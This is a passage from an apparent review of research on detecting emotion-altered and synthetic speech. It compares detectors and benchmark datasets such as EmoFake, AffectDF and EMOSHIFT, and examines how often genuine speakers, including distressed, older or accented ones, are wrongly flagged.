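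They first checked this on a small scale. They used 100 genuine recordings to find the combinations of style and language features that correlated most strongly, then measured the same correlation for five new speakers. The correlation was 0.308 for genuine speech and between 0.202 and 0.253 for speech from six generators. The two voice converters, at 0.214 and 0.252, fell within the range of the text-to-speech systems, so these figures give little reason to think that conversion preserves the connection between style and language better than text-to-speech does.

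The full system learns the connection from genuine speech alone. It takes style features from the lower layers of an encoder fine-tuned for emotion recognition, and language features from the higher layers of one fine-tuned for transcription. Two small networks compress these into vectors Sₜ and Lₜ for each moment t, and training minimises

Loss = (1/T) Σₜ ‖Sₜ − Lₜ‖² + λ · (redundancy penalty)

where T is the number of moments. The first term pulls the two vectors together. It would be zero if both networks always returned the same constant, so the second term penalises features that merely repeat one another. In a later stage, a classifier learns from genuine and fake speech, using the compressed vectors along with the original features.

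On clips of public figures, the equal error rate (EER) was 25.8% with the compressed vectors and 25.1% with the original features. Combining the two lowered it to 12.9%, which suggests that they detect different faults. In one fake clip, the only obvious fault was an unnaturally long pause on either side of "but not", which only the compressed vectors detected. The distances between Sₜ and Lₜ in real speech still overlapped heavily with those in fake speech, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the system may flag real people whose speech is unusual.

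SLIM may not detect a mismatch between tone and meaning, such as a despairing sentence in a cheerful voice, even though it seems well suited to the task. Its training compares the vectors moment by moment, so it may learn how a voice shapes each sound rather than whether the tone suits the meaning. The experiments did not include emotional voice conversion. Because the style encoder comes from emotion recognition, a perturbation that misleads an emotion recogniser might also disturb SLIM.

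### Learning the melody of real speech

ProSDD also begins with genuine speech, in this case about 100 hours of audiobooks. The system hides stretches of a recording from an XLS-R encoder and trains it to identify what belongs there. The right answer p⁺ combines a description of the speaker with the pitch, loudness and voice activity at that moment. The encoder has to pick it out from 100 wrong answers, half with the same speaker at another moment and half with the same melody but another speaker:

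Loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

s⁺ is the similarity between the encoder's prediction and the right answer, sⱼ is its similarity to wrong answer j, and τ is 0.07. With so small a τ, a lead of 0.1 in similarity makes the right answer about four times as likely as a wrong one. The encoder therefore has to learn how one person's voice moves from moment to moment, and how people differ.

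Next, the encoder learns to separate real from fake speech. Training on the first task continues at a low weight so that the encoder retains what it learned earlier. The finished detector needs only the encoder and a simple classifier.

Mahapatra and colleagues tested what each step contributes by removing it. All versions trained on ASVspoof 2019:

| Version | ASVspoof 2019 | EmoFake | Emotional text-to-speech |
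|---|---|---|---|
| No melody task | 6.78% | 14.02% | 10.02% |
| Melody task only alongside fake detection | 5.14% | 6.37% | 15.02% |
| Full ProSDD | 0.42% | 3.70% | 9.54% |

The method helped a lot on converted speech, but on emotional text-to-speech it was only slightly better than the version without any melody task. That version is also a weak baseline. Another detector built on XLS-R had an EER of 0.56% on ASVspoof 2019, so something other than the missing melody task probably limited the baseline's performance.

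### Looking at single sounds

Averaging over a sentence can hide a fault in one consonant, so Nallaguntla and colleagues cut recordings into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and trained a separate classifier for each of 38 English phonemes. They used two speakers and two converters from EmoFake, with 700 genuine and 700 converted sentences for each combination of converter and emotion.

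Accuracy ranged from 65.0% to 95.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The lowest was for "sh" and the highest for "y", both in the same converter's sad speech. A detector could combine results from many sounds by majority vote. If it were right about each sound 78% of the time and its errors were independent, a vote over 21 sounds would be right more than 99% of the time. However, errors within a sentence are unlikely to be independent, and the paper reports no result for whole sentences.

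The team also measured how far the encodings of real and converted sounds differ, and found the largest differences in complex vowels and in sounds such as "sh" and "ch". They suggest that these sounds are the hardest to generate. Small samples could also explain the result, because differences estimated from few examples tend to come out too large. The rare "oo" in "book" had some of the largest differences, and very common sounds such as "n" and "t" had some of the smallest. The accuracies for "oy" move in steps of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test used only about 16 examples of that sound.

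Sounds with larger differences were often easier to detect, but the correlation was statistically significant in only seven of 16 comparisons. The paper includes no test of whether classifiers trained on one converter can detect speech altered by the other, so the faults they learned may be specific to each converter.

### Synthetic speech and altered emotion

All of these detectors estimate whether speech is synthetic or converted. A service that relies on an emotion label needs to know whether software has changed the emotion, and the answers can differ:

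| Recording | Synthetic or converted? | Emotion changed by software? |
|---|---|---|
| A sad caller acts cheerful | No | No |
| A caller uses accent conversion | Yes | Perhaps, by accident |
| Text-to-speech reads a script in a sad voice | Yes | No original emotion to change |
| A converter makes a sad caller sound cheerful | Yes | Yes |
| Someone adds adversarial noise to a sad call | No, but altered | Not to a listener, though the label may change |

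A detector that looks for vocoder traces may miss adversarial noise (the last row), which leaves the original voice in place and needs no vocoder.

The detectors above leave the second question unanswered. The gate in the 2025 ensemble outputs an emotion, but only the one the recording now seems to express. Nallaguntla and colleagues compared genuine angry speech with speech converted to sound angry. Both had the same apparent emotion, so the classifiers could succeed by detecting traces of any kind of processing. The pattern the researchers found across phonemes also matches earlier findings on synthetic speech without emotional conversion.

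A direct test would run two sets of recordings, one of neutral speech and one of happy speech, through the same converter with "happy" as the target. Both sets would then sound happy and carry the converter's traces, but only the originally neutral speech would have had its emotion changed. A detector that could tell the two sets apart, for speakers and converters it had not trained on, would be detecting altered emotion.

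Such a detector might work on today's converters because some of the original emotion can survive conversion, as it did in early versions of EmoCat. Better converters will leave less of the original emotion to detect. If converted happy speech had exactly the same statistical properties as happy speech processed without a change of emotion, no detector could do better than chance from the recording alone.

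## How accurate are detectors on emotion-altered speech in tests?

The same trained detector can have an equal error rate (EER) below 1% on one collection of emotional fakes and close to 30% on another. Most published tests use one of three collections. EmoFake contains only emotional voice conversion, EmoSpoof-TTS contains text-to-speech, and AffectDF mixes both with ordinary voice conversion and the output of audio-language models. All three take most or all of their genuine speech from ESD, so the results mainly apply to acted speech.

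### Emotional conversion alone

EmoFake tests whether detectors can spot fakes made by converters that weren't used in the training data. Zhao and colleagues made the training fakes with two converters and the test fakes with five others. In each language, the test set has 14,000 fakes and 3,500 genuine recordings, all from one man and one woman who don't appear in the training data. Every fake in the test set began as sad speech.

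The team first trained five detectors on older collections. The English versions trained on ASVspoof 2019. Later the team trained them again on EmoFake's own training data. The figures are EERs:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 | EmoFake | EmoFake, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 7.6% | 13.5% | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| RawNet2 | 5.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% | 7.9% |
| SENet | 6.0% | 22.5% | 45.0% | 18.3% |
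| ResNet34 | 3.1% | 23.2% | 25.2% | 16.9% |
| AASIST | 2.0% | 16.1% | 9.8% | 3.7% |

LCNN, SENet and ResNet34 are convolutional networks that work on a hand-designed summary of the spectrum.

All five detectors did worse on EmoFake than on ASVspoof 2019. According to the paper, the same was true of ASVspoof 2021, but AASIST did clearly better on EmoFake than on that collection, and LCNN's two results differ by only half a point. The ASVspoof 2021 recordings used here were derived from ASVspoof 2019 and sent through telephone and internet-call systems. So for three of the five detectors, this transmission hurt performance about as much as emotional conversion did, or more.

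AASIST's advantage on EmoFake may not be stable. *AffectDF* repeated the comparison and reports an EER for AASIST of 13.6% on EmoFake and 8.2% on ASVspoof 2021. Two newer detectors did better than AASIST on EmoFake in that test. One was XLSR-Mamba, which combines an XLS-R encoder with a recent kind of sequence model, and the other was ProSDD, which did only slightly better. Three papers report EERs of 8.1%, 13.1% and 14.7% for RawNet2 on ASVspoof 2021, all after training on ASVspoof 2019, so a gap of a few points between papers is weak evidence of a real difference.

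The Chinese results contradict the idea of a general decline more clearly. The five detectors were trained on data from ADD 2022, a Chinese detection competition. Their EERs were 27–58% on that competition's test and 47–58% on the following year's, but 10–39% on EmoFake. Each detector did better on EmoFake than on either competition test. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of fakes in the competitions, which include recordings with only a short synthetic passage. They still describe a decline in Chinese, which their figures don't show.

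### Convincing conversions and detectable ones

A conversion that fools an emotion recogniser need not be hard to detect. The table below compares how often each converter produced the intended emotion with how hard its output was to detect. The first figure is an average over the four target emotions, and the second is the median EER of the five detectors before they trained on EmoFake:

| Converter | Intended emotion, English | EER, English | Intended emotion, Chinese | EER, Chinese |
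|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN-EVC | 99.7% | 7.8% | 99.7% | 46.1% |
| Seq2Seq-EVC | 98.3% | 26.4% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| CycleGAN-EVC | 97.1% | 21.2% | 97.0% | 25.9% |
| EmoCycleGAN | 96.3% | 20.4% | 97.3% | 31.3% |
| CycleTransGAN | 74.3% | 40.1% | 97.8% | 16.7% |

In English, StarGAN-EVC was the most successful converter and the easiest for all five detectors to catch. In Chinese it was just as successful, but it was the hardest to catch for every detector except AASIST. CycleTransGAN, by contrast, was the hardest to catch for four of the five English detectors and the easiest for all the Chinese ones.

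StarGAN-EVC's success rate was the same in both languages, so it can't explain the reversal. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a detector does better on converters that resemble the generators in its training data, and the English and Chinese detectors were trained on different collections. Their explanation fits the figures, but the languages and the converters' training data also differed, and either could have contributed. The success rates are only a rough guide, because the recogniser used to measure them was tested on the clips it had trained on.

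### What more training fixed

Training on EmoFake lowered the EER of every English detector, but accuracy still varied widely across the five unfamiliar converters in the test. ResNet34's overall EER was 16.9%, with 46.4% on the sequence-to-sequence converter and 2–3% on each of the other four. SENet had 49.1% on the same converter and 3–8% on the rest, so both detectors were close to guessing on sequence-to-sequence conversions.

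Differences between target emotions were much smaller. ResNet34's EER was 16.0% for speech converted to neutral and 17.6% for speech converted to happy. The one large exception is AASIST's EER of 17.57% on speech converted to angry, compared with 1–4% for the other targets. That figure is probably a misprint, because it repeats the number directly above it in the published table and is hard to reconcile with AASIST's overall EER of 3.65%.

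AASIST's EER on Chinese speech rose from 9.5% to 11.3% after training on EmoFake. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the sequence-to-sequence converter alone, but AASIST's EER on CycleTransGAN also rose, from 0.8% to 6.5%.

Some of the improvement from the extra training may come from learning to recognize unaltered ESD recordings, rather than emotional conversion. EmoFake contains both converted speech and genuine ESD speech, and the genuine speech has the same sentences and the same kind of recording room as the test.

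### An error rate above 50%

Before the extra training, SENet had an EER of 65.1% on English speech from CycleTransGAN. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to score genuine speech as more suspicious than altered speech. Reversing its decisions would lower the EER to 34.9%.

No operator could rely on reversing the detector's scores, because SENet ranked the ASVspoof 2019 recordings correctly, with an equal error rate (EER) of 6%. The operator would have to know in advance which recordings the detector would rank backwards.

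Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, report a more extreme case, in which AASIST had an EER of 86.3% on a set built from MSP-Podcast. Given one genuine and one synthetic recording at random, it would rate the genuine one as more likely fake about 93% of the time. A detector can only be wrong this consistently if it responds to some real difference between the two groups. In this set, the researchers had joined each genuine recording from two pieces, while the software generated each synthetic one in a single pass. Three of the seven detectors they tested gave higher fake scores to the moments around a join. AASIST wasn't one of them, so it must have responded to some other difference.

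### Emotional text-to-speech

EmoSpoof-TTS allows a cleaner comparison between neutral and emotional fakes. In 2025, Mahapatra and colleagues generated 36,000 clips with three text-to-speech systems that imitate a short reference recording. Each synthetic clip has a genuine counterpart in which the same actor reads the same sentence with the same emotion. The team tested a version of RawNet2 that had trained only on ASVspoof 2019, where its EER was 4.6%:

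| Text-to-speech system | Neutral | Happy | Angry | Sad | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleTTS2 | 39.0% | 45.0% | 35.2% | 46.8% | 43.1% |
| F5-TTS | 38.1% | 38.4% | 39.4% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| CosyVoice | 42.2% | 39.6% | 39.8% | 47.5% | 42.7% |

RawNet2 was already unreliable on neutral speech, although Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that emotional speech makes detectors unreliable. Its equal error rate (EER) was 34 points higher on neutral StyleTTS2 clips than on ASVspoof 2019, and another five points higher on StyleTTS2 clips with the three emotions. For CosyVoice, the increases were 38 points and 0.3 points.

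Sad speech was the hardest to classify with all three systems, while angry speech from StyleTTS2 was easier than neutral speech. *AffectDF* reprints the StyleTTS2 results with the angry and sad figures swapped. The original paper's text and table match, so the version above is probably right.

### AffectDF's larger test

*AffectDF*, from August 2026, covers far more ways of making a fake. It contains about 260 hours of speech in five emotions, produced by 21 "attacks" based on 14 distinct models, some of them used in more than one way. Five attacks supply the training data, two are used for tuning, and 14 appear only in the test. The test includes 165,360 fakes and 10,108 genuine recordings from eight speakers, four of them ESD actors and four from MSP-Podcast.

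The team tested whether crude differences in sound could reveal the fakes. A simple classifier using eight measures, such as loudness, clipping and the share of high-frequency energy, had an equal error rate (EER) of 53% on AffectDF, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That rules out a shortcut based on these measures, but not on others.

The next table shows detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. XLSR-SLS combines information from several layers of an XLS-R encoder. ASVspoof 2024, which the paper calls ASVspoof 5, is a recent collection of mostly neutral speech:

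| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | EmoFake | ASVspoof 2024 | AffectDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 4.6% | 21.7% | 40.7% | 59.7% |
| AASIST | 0.8% | 13.6% | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| XLSR-SLS | 0.6% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 44.9% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 0.2% | 0.7% | 15.5% | 29.8% |
| ProSDD | 0.4% | 3.7% | 16.1% | 31.0% |

XLSR-Mamba made almost no errors on EmoFake, but its equal error rate on AffectDF was 29.8%. EmoFake's converters come from papers published between 2019 and 2022, so a good result on EmoFake is weak evidence that a detector can catch speech altered with current software.

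Different training data changed the results, but not always for the better:

| Detector | Trained on ASVspoof 2024, tested on AffectDF | Trained and tested on AffectDF | Trained on AffectDF, tested on ASVspoof 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 33.0% | 23.2% | 43.0% |
| AASIST | 18.0% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| XLSR-SLS | 32.3% | 36.2% | 64.8% |
| XLSR-Mamba | 35.3% | 41.6% | 46.5% |
| ProSDD | 12.5% | 48.1% | 58.2% |

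Four of the five detectors did better when trained on ASVspoof 2024 than when trained on AffectDF. *AffectDF* concludes that current detectors learn cues specific to particular attacks and that more emotional data doesn't solve the problem. The make-up of the training data may matter just as much. A single model, Qwen2.5-Omni, produced 78% of the fakes in AffectDF's training set, and the 6,000 genuine recordings come from only four actors. A detector could do well in training by learning little more than that model's traces. The result is therefore better evidence about this training set than about emotional training in general.

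The lowest error rate was ProSDD's 12.5%, after training on ASVspoof 2024. At that rate, the detector would flag about 1,260 of the 10,108 genuine recordings as fake and pass about 20,650 of the fakes as genuine. This assumes a threshold chosen after the test to make the two error rates equal. ProSDD and AffectDF come largely from the same research group, so an independent test would be valuable.

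*HuLA* (2025) offers some support for ProSDD's approach of learning the melody of genuine speech first. It describes a detector that starts by learning to predict pitch and voicing in real speech, and reports that this detector consistently outperformed strong baselines on expressive and emotional fakes. But ProSDD's results on the same test varied from 12.5% to 48.1% depending on its training data, so the method doesn't guarantee a good detector.

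### Results by attack and by speaking style

AffectDF's overall EERs combine attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. The paper gives separate results for one voice converter, GenVC, and two text-to-speech systems, each applied to both acted ESD speech and spontaneous podcast speech. In these attacks GenVC changes the speaker, not the emotion. A selection of detectors shows how irregular the pattern is:

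| Detector and training data | GenVC, acted | GenVC, spontaneous | StyleTTS2, acted | StyleTTS2, spontaneous | F5-TTS, acted | F5-TTS, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-Mamba, ASVspoof 2019 | 6.4% | 22.2% | 27.4% | 27.1% | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| ProSDD, ASVspoof 2019 | 14.2% | 9.4% | 18.5% | 54.2% | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| ProSDD, ASVspoof 2024 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 37.1% |
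| RawNet2, AffectDF | 34.4% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.7% |

The results in RawNet2's last row are consistent with its training data. AffectDF's training set includes three text-to-speech systems but no conventional voice converter. RawNet2 did very well on new text-to-speech systems but missed much of GenVC's acted output. Its success on GenVC's spontaneous output is harder to explain.

Neither acted nor spontaneous speech was consistently harder for the detectors. Four of the five did worse on acted fakes after training on ASVspoof 2019, and four did worse on spontaneous fakes after training on ASVspoof 2024, though AASIST's two results in the latter case were nearly equal. Because the pattern changed with the training data, these results don't show that spontaneous emotion is harder for detectors in general.

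The ESD and podcast clips also differ in length, not just speaking style. The acted ESD clips last about three seconds on average and the spontaneous podcast clips about six. Most of the detectors take in around four seconds at a time, so they have to pad many acted clips and cut many spontaneous ones.

### Audio-language models as detectors

Audio-language models can make emotional fakes, and *AffectDF* also tested whether they can find them. The team asked three models to listen to each recording and return a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be fake. It then fine-tuned a small one, Voxtral, on labelled recordings:

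| Model | ASVspoof 2019 | EmoFake | AffectDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, prompt only | 29.5% | 25.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompt only | 42.4% | 34.2% | 39.8% |
| Voxtral, prompt only | 46.1% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Voxtral, trained on ASVspoof 2019 | 3.1% | 8.7% | 26.2% |
| Voxtral, trained on AffectDF | 19.5% | 29.0% | 26.1% |

The models were poor detectors when given only a prompt. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, because the team used one fixed prompt and didn't test others. Models can also be bad at producing a well-calibrated number, so the team instead scored the fine-tuned Voxtral by comparing the probabilities it gave to the answers "0" and "1".

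Voxtral's 26.2% after training on ASVspoof 2019 was better than any conventional detector's result with the same training, but like them, it lost most of its accuracy on unfamiliar fakes. The experiment covers only one fine-tuned model, with about three billion parameters, so it doesn't show what a larger one could do.

### How well do detectors find emotional conversion?

EmoFake has the clearest separate results for emotional conversion. Across the two papers, conventional detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 had equal error rates between 0.7% and 45% on its English test. When they were trained on ASVspoof 2024, whose fakes are all text-to-speech, the range in *AffectDF* was 21–63%.

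Newer emotional converters produced about two-thirds of the fakes in AffectDF's test: 63,000 clips from Kimi-Audio and 24,000 each from Vevo2 and GenVC. The paper gives no separate EER for any of them. It gives separate results for only six other attacks, which produced 18% of the test fakes, and none of the six changes the emotion of a recording.

ProSDD's overall results give weak evidence about how well it detects emotional conversion. After training on ASVspoof 2019, its EER was 31.0% on the whole test, 16.5% on the three acted attacks with separate results and 29.7% on the three spontaneous ones, so the remaining attacks, most of them emotional conversion, were probably harder for it. After training on ASVspoof 2024, the corresponding EERs were 12.5%, 13.7% and 23.1%, which suggests the remaining attacks were easier. The genuine recordings differ between these comparisons, so neither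 can give an error rate for emotional conversion.

Even a separate figure for Kimi-Audio would be hard to interpret. In the tests described earlier, automatic judges found the requested emotion in at most about a quarter of its conversions, so many of its clips in AffectDF may be synthetic copies whose emotion barely changed. Detecting those clips would still help find synthetic speech, but it would show little about how well detectors find speech whose emotion was successfully changed.

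### Is emotion the cause?

*AffectDF* summarises its main results under the heading "Emotion Breaks Cross-Domain Generalization", but the comparison behind them also changes the generators, speakers and recording conditions. Several other results suggest that emotion accounts for only a small part of the decline in detector performance.

The five detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 also failed badly on ASVspoof 2024, which is mostly neutral speech. The increase in each detector's equal error rate (EER) was between 51% and 65% of its increase on AffectDF. The comparison is imperfect because ASVspoof 2024 includes some expressive text-to-speech and some adversarial attacks, but it shows that unfamiliar fakes can greatly increase errors even when a dataset doesn't focus on emotion.

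Results on AffectDF suggest that emotion isn't the main problem, since neutral fakes weren't among the easiest to detect. Across the five conventional detectors and three training sets, neutral speech had the highest EER in seven of 15 cases, happy speech in seven, and surprised speech in one. Detectors trained on AffectDF's emotional speech also did poorly on neutral speech in ASVspoof 2019, with EERs of 43–65%. Failure in both directions is consistent with detectors depending on the particular recordings and generators they were trained on.

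Recording conditions can matter even when the generators stay the same. Chen and Koppisetti used three text-to-speech systems to imitate both ESD and OMG-Emotion, a collection of monologues from online videos. The following EERs are for recordings in which one emotion lasts throughout:

| Detector | ESD | Online videos |
|---|---|---|
| Alethia | 12.8% | 36.4% |
| SLIM | 20.5% | 70.1% |
| XLSR-SLS | 28.7% | 35.9% |
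| XLSR-Mamba | 29.2% | 38.7% |
| ProSDD | 39.2% | 54.5% |
| AASIST | 41.0% | 32.7% |
| RawNet2 | 45.2% | 31.8% |

All seven detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019. Alethia is a recent encoder built for detecting fake voices, and Koppisetti helped develop both Alethia and SLIM. Five detectors did worse on the videos, SLIM by almost 50 points, while the two oldest did better. The speakers, words and mix of emotions changed along with the recording conditions, so the whole difference can't be attributed to microphones and background noise.

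Emotion does have an effect of its own, and it may be easier to see in detectors that otherwise work. RawNet2's EER on neutral text-to-speech was already near 40%, which left little room for emotion to make it worse. After Mahapatra and colleagues fine-tuned it into the general detector described earlier, its EER on sad speech was more than twice that on neutral speech. On ESD, Chen and Koppisetti found that SLIM's EER rose from 4% for sad speech to 42% for surprised speech, and Alethia's from 4% to 20%, although the speakers and generators were the same for every emotion. These EERs don't show whether the detectors scored the fakes as more genuine or the genuine recordings as more fake.

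The two results also differ on sad speech, which was the hardest emotion in one test and among the easiest in the other. An emotion's difficulty seems to depend on the combination of detector and generator. For example, in the phoneme study of emotional conversion by Nallaguntla and colleagues, classifiers distinguished genuine from converted surprise 82% of the time with one converter and 74% with the other, averaged over 15 vowels. For sad speech, the figures were 85% and 83%. The speakers and sentences were the same throughout. The researchers see the difficulty of particular sounds as a general property of voice conversion, not a consequence of changing the emotion.

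AffectDF could be used for a more direct test. It includes one set of recordings in which Vevo2 converted only the speaker, and another in which it converted both speaker and emotion. If a detector missed more fakes in the second set, with the same threshold and comparable source recordings, the emotional change would be the likely cause. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but the published files label every clip by attack and emotion, so other researchers could calculate it.

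## Do detectors mistake genuine emotion for manipulation?

A detector can harm people who have not altered their voices. If someone breaks down on a call to a welfare office and the detector flags the recording, staff may dismiss real distress as fake. Callers who most need help may be at the greatest risk of being wrongly flagged, because panic, crying or illness can make a voice sound very different from the calm speech used to train many detectors.

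Many research detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, where the genuine speech is read aloud in a studio. The training portion has only 20 speakers (Dar and Ross, 2026, *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*) and 2,580 genuine recordings (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024, *FairSSD*). Encoders such as XLS-R were trained on far more speech, but a detector built on one may still have learned what counts as genuine from those 20 people.

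### Speech that changes emotion partway through

Chen and Koppisetti built the EMOSHIFT benchmark to test how detectors respond when emotion changes within a recording. It appeared in October 2026 and contains 7,240 genuine and 9,720 synthetic recordings, each with two parts. The parts express the same emotion in stable recordings and different emotions in changing ones, for example calm and then angry.

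| Collection | Genuine | Synthetic | Source of the genuine recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 800 | 2,400 | Two acted sentences by one speaker, joined |
| OMG-Emotion | 440 | 1,320 | Continuous excerpts from online videos |
| IEMOCAP | 1,600 | 1,600 | Two passages of acted conversation by one speaker, joined |
| MSP-Podcast | 4,400 | 4,400 | Two podcast passages by one speaker, joined |

Only OMG-Emotion has genuine speakers who change emotion in one continuous recording. ESD allows the most closely matched comparison, because the stable and changing versions begin with the same recording and continue with the same actor speaking the same sentence, but in a different emotion in each version.

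For IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, the researchers used ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, each scaled from 0 to 1, to measure how far apart the two parts are:

d = √(ΔV² + ΔA² + ΔD²)

If valence falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while arousal rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the distance d is 0.85. The IEMOCAP recordings in which emotion changes all have distances of at least 0.84, so their swings are extreme.

Chen and Koppisetti set a threshold for each detector and collection at the equal error rate on stable speech, then used the same threshold on changing speech.

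### False alarms when genuine emotion changes

The next table shows how many percentage points the false-alarm rate rose or fell when genuine speech changed emotion:

| Detector | ESD | OMG-Emotion | IEMOCAP | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | −3.0 | −3.2 | +18.6 | +7.7 |
| AASIST | −6.7 | −0.9 | +24.4 | +6.5 |
| XLSR-SLS | −3.7 | −1.4 | −12.5 | +0.4 |
| XLSR-Mamba | −2.7 | −0.9 | −10.1 | +0.9 |
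| ProSDD | −10.8 | −5.9 | −4.2 | about +10 |
| SLIM | +3.0 | −0.9 | +4.0 | about +10 |
| Alethia | −0.5 | +5.9 | +16.4 | about +10 |

These results don't support the claim that detectors generally mistake changing emotion for manipulation. On ESD and OMG-Emotion, six of the seven detectors flagged fewer genuine recordings when the emotion changed. Many of the differences on OMG-Emotion are tiny, since 0.9 percentage points is two of the 220 recordings with changing emotion.

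The large increases on IEMOCAP also come from detectors that were already failing there. AASIST flagged 53.2% of the stable genuine recordings and about 78% of the changing ones, while RawNet2 flagged 60.5% and about 79%. No service could use a detector that flags more than half of its genuine callers, so these results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in practice.

Chen and Koppisetti also compared scores directly, using the log-odds:

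s = log(p / (1 − p))

AASIST's average score for genuine IEMOCAP speech, measured as the log-odds that a recording is fake, was 1.66 higher when the emotion changed. An increase of that size would raise an estimated probability of 50% to 84%. Adjusting for the speaker, the length of the recording and the emotion ratings of both parts reduced the increase to 1.38. On MSP-Podcast, the same adjustment removed the smaller increases for AASIST and RawNet2, but those for SLIM and Alethia remained.

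AASIST and RawNet2 seem sensitive to rising agitation. On IEMOCAP, their scores for genuine speech were 2.2 and 1.9 higher when the second part was more activated than the first than they were for stable speech that began at a similar level. When the second part was less activated, both scores were only 0.8 higher. The podcasts showed a similar pattern. A caller who starts calmly and ends up shouting might therefore be more likely to set off one of these detectors than a caller who goes quiet, though nobody has tested this on real calls.

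### Misses when synthetic emotion changes

Changing emotion had the opposite effect on synthetic speech in OMG-Emotion. All seven detectors missed more fakes when the emotion changed, with increases ranging from 9.7 points for SLIM to 25.3 points for XLSR-Mamba.

The detectors don't show the same vulnerability on the other collections. On ESD, the miss rate for changing fakes was 6.8 points higher for XLSR-SLS and 4.3 points higher for XLSR-Mamba, but lower for RawNet2 and SLIM. On IEMOCAP, it was 0.9 to 7.4 points lower for all seven detectors, and on MSP-Podcast it barely differed.

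The choice of speech generator may explain some of this disagreement. Chen and Koppisetti made the ESD and OMG-Emotion fakes with three text-to-speech systems that follow emotion categories or written descriptions. They made the others with one system that follows continuous ratings of valence, arousal and dominance, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the generator from that of the collection. It also includes no voice conversion, so the results don't show how often detectors miss a real recording whose emotion someone has altered.

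### Emotion identity and joins

Some emotions are harder for a detector than others, so recordings that change emotion might score differently simply because they contain different emotions. To prevent this in ESD, the researchers used all 20 possible ordered changes between five emotions equally often. For OMG-Emotion, they compared each fake that changed emotion with stable fakes in its starting and ending emotions, made by the same generator. The changing fakes still scored lower with all seven detectors, by 0.41 to 3.42 in log-odds.

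Joins between recordings raise some detectors' scores but explain little of the difference between stable and changing speech. Two of the three generators used for OMG-Emotion produce the whole recording in one pass, without joins, and nearly every detector still gave their changing fakes lower scores than their stable ones. In genuine speech, Alethia's score was higher around joins than in the rest of the recording, by 4.5 in stable podcast speech and 4.7 in changing speech. Joins may still contribute to the high false-alarm rates on IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast, where only the genuine recordings have them.

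Detectors trained on more varied genuine speech than ASVspoof 2019 contains might respond differently. Both researchers work for Reality Defender, which has an interest in showing that existing detectors need improvement. But the company's own detector, SLIM, did poorly, with an equal error rate of 85.1% on stable IEMOCAP speech.

EMOSHIFT measures what happens when emotion changes. It doesn't test whether someone who sounds distressed throughout a call is flagged more often than someone who sounds calm throughout, a comparison that matters more to a welfare service. Its ESD results for single emotions are equal error rates, which can't show whether this happens.

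### Gender, age and accent

More evidence on false alarms comes from comparisons between groups of speakers. Yadav and colleagues ran six detectors on genuine English speech from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. All six had trained on ASVspoof 2019, and the team set each threshold at the equal error rate on that collection's test set. The two detectors with the fewest false alarms, one that combines wav2vec2 with AASIST and one called PS3DT, flagged these shares of speakers with US accents:

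| Speakers | wav2vec2 with AASIST | PS3DT |
|---|---|---|
| Men in their 20s | 27.0% | 74.9% |
| Women in their 20s | 29.1% | 52.5% |
| Men in their 30s | 21.4% | 81.4% |
| Women in their 30s | 23.8% | 41.5% |
| Men in their 60s | 28.7% | 76.3% |
| Women in their 60s | 17.3% | 64.7% |

The other four detectors flagged between 72% and 100% of every group in this comparison. The best of them had an equal error rate of 0.23% on ASVspoof 2019, so the move to ordinary volunteers' recordings increased errors far more than most of the differences between groups did.

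The evidence that men face more false alarms than women is less uniform than two papers suggest. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) cites an audit of six detectors as evidence that men face more false alarms regardless of a detector's design, and *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the findings of *FairSSD* in similar terms. In the actual results, however, the wav2vec2 detector flagged slightly more women than men in two of the three age groups, and another detector flagged 80.7% of women in their 60s but 72.1% of men. The reasons for such gaps are unclear. *What You Train Is What You Get* notes that earlier studies didn't vary the balance of men and women in the training data, so they can't show whether that balance determines which group has more errors.

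The largest gaps were between accents. The wav2vec2 detector's false-alarm rate was 52 percentage points higher for South Asian women in their 20s than for Canadian women of the same age. But accent may not fully explain the gaps, because the same detector's rate was 40 points higher for Australian women than for Canadian women, yet among men it flagged Australians least often. The team sampled clips rather than speakers, so a group's result could mostly reflect a few people who contributed many clips, and the microphones and rooms they used.

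The results also depend on the threshold. When Yadav and colleagues instead chose a threshold at which the wav2vec2 detector missed 8% of the fakes in ASVspoof 2019, it flagged 2.7% of men in their 20s with US accents, down from 27.0%. The gap between South Asian and Canadian women shrank but was still almost 27 percentage points.

Detectors can also miss more fakes in some age groups, rather than raise more false alarms. Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025), in *SCDF*, tested five detectors built on XLS-R, using speech from 50 speakers at the European Parliament. One detector's equal error rate was 9.2% for speakers aged 20 to 39 and 16.7% for those over 70. The researchers conclude that detectors are less likely to catch fakes of older speakers. Detectors' scores for genuine speech did not differ significantly across five languages, but the study had only 25 genuine recordings per speaker,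 all from people used to public speaking.

### Stuttering

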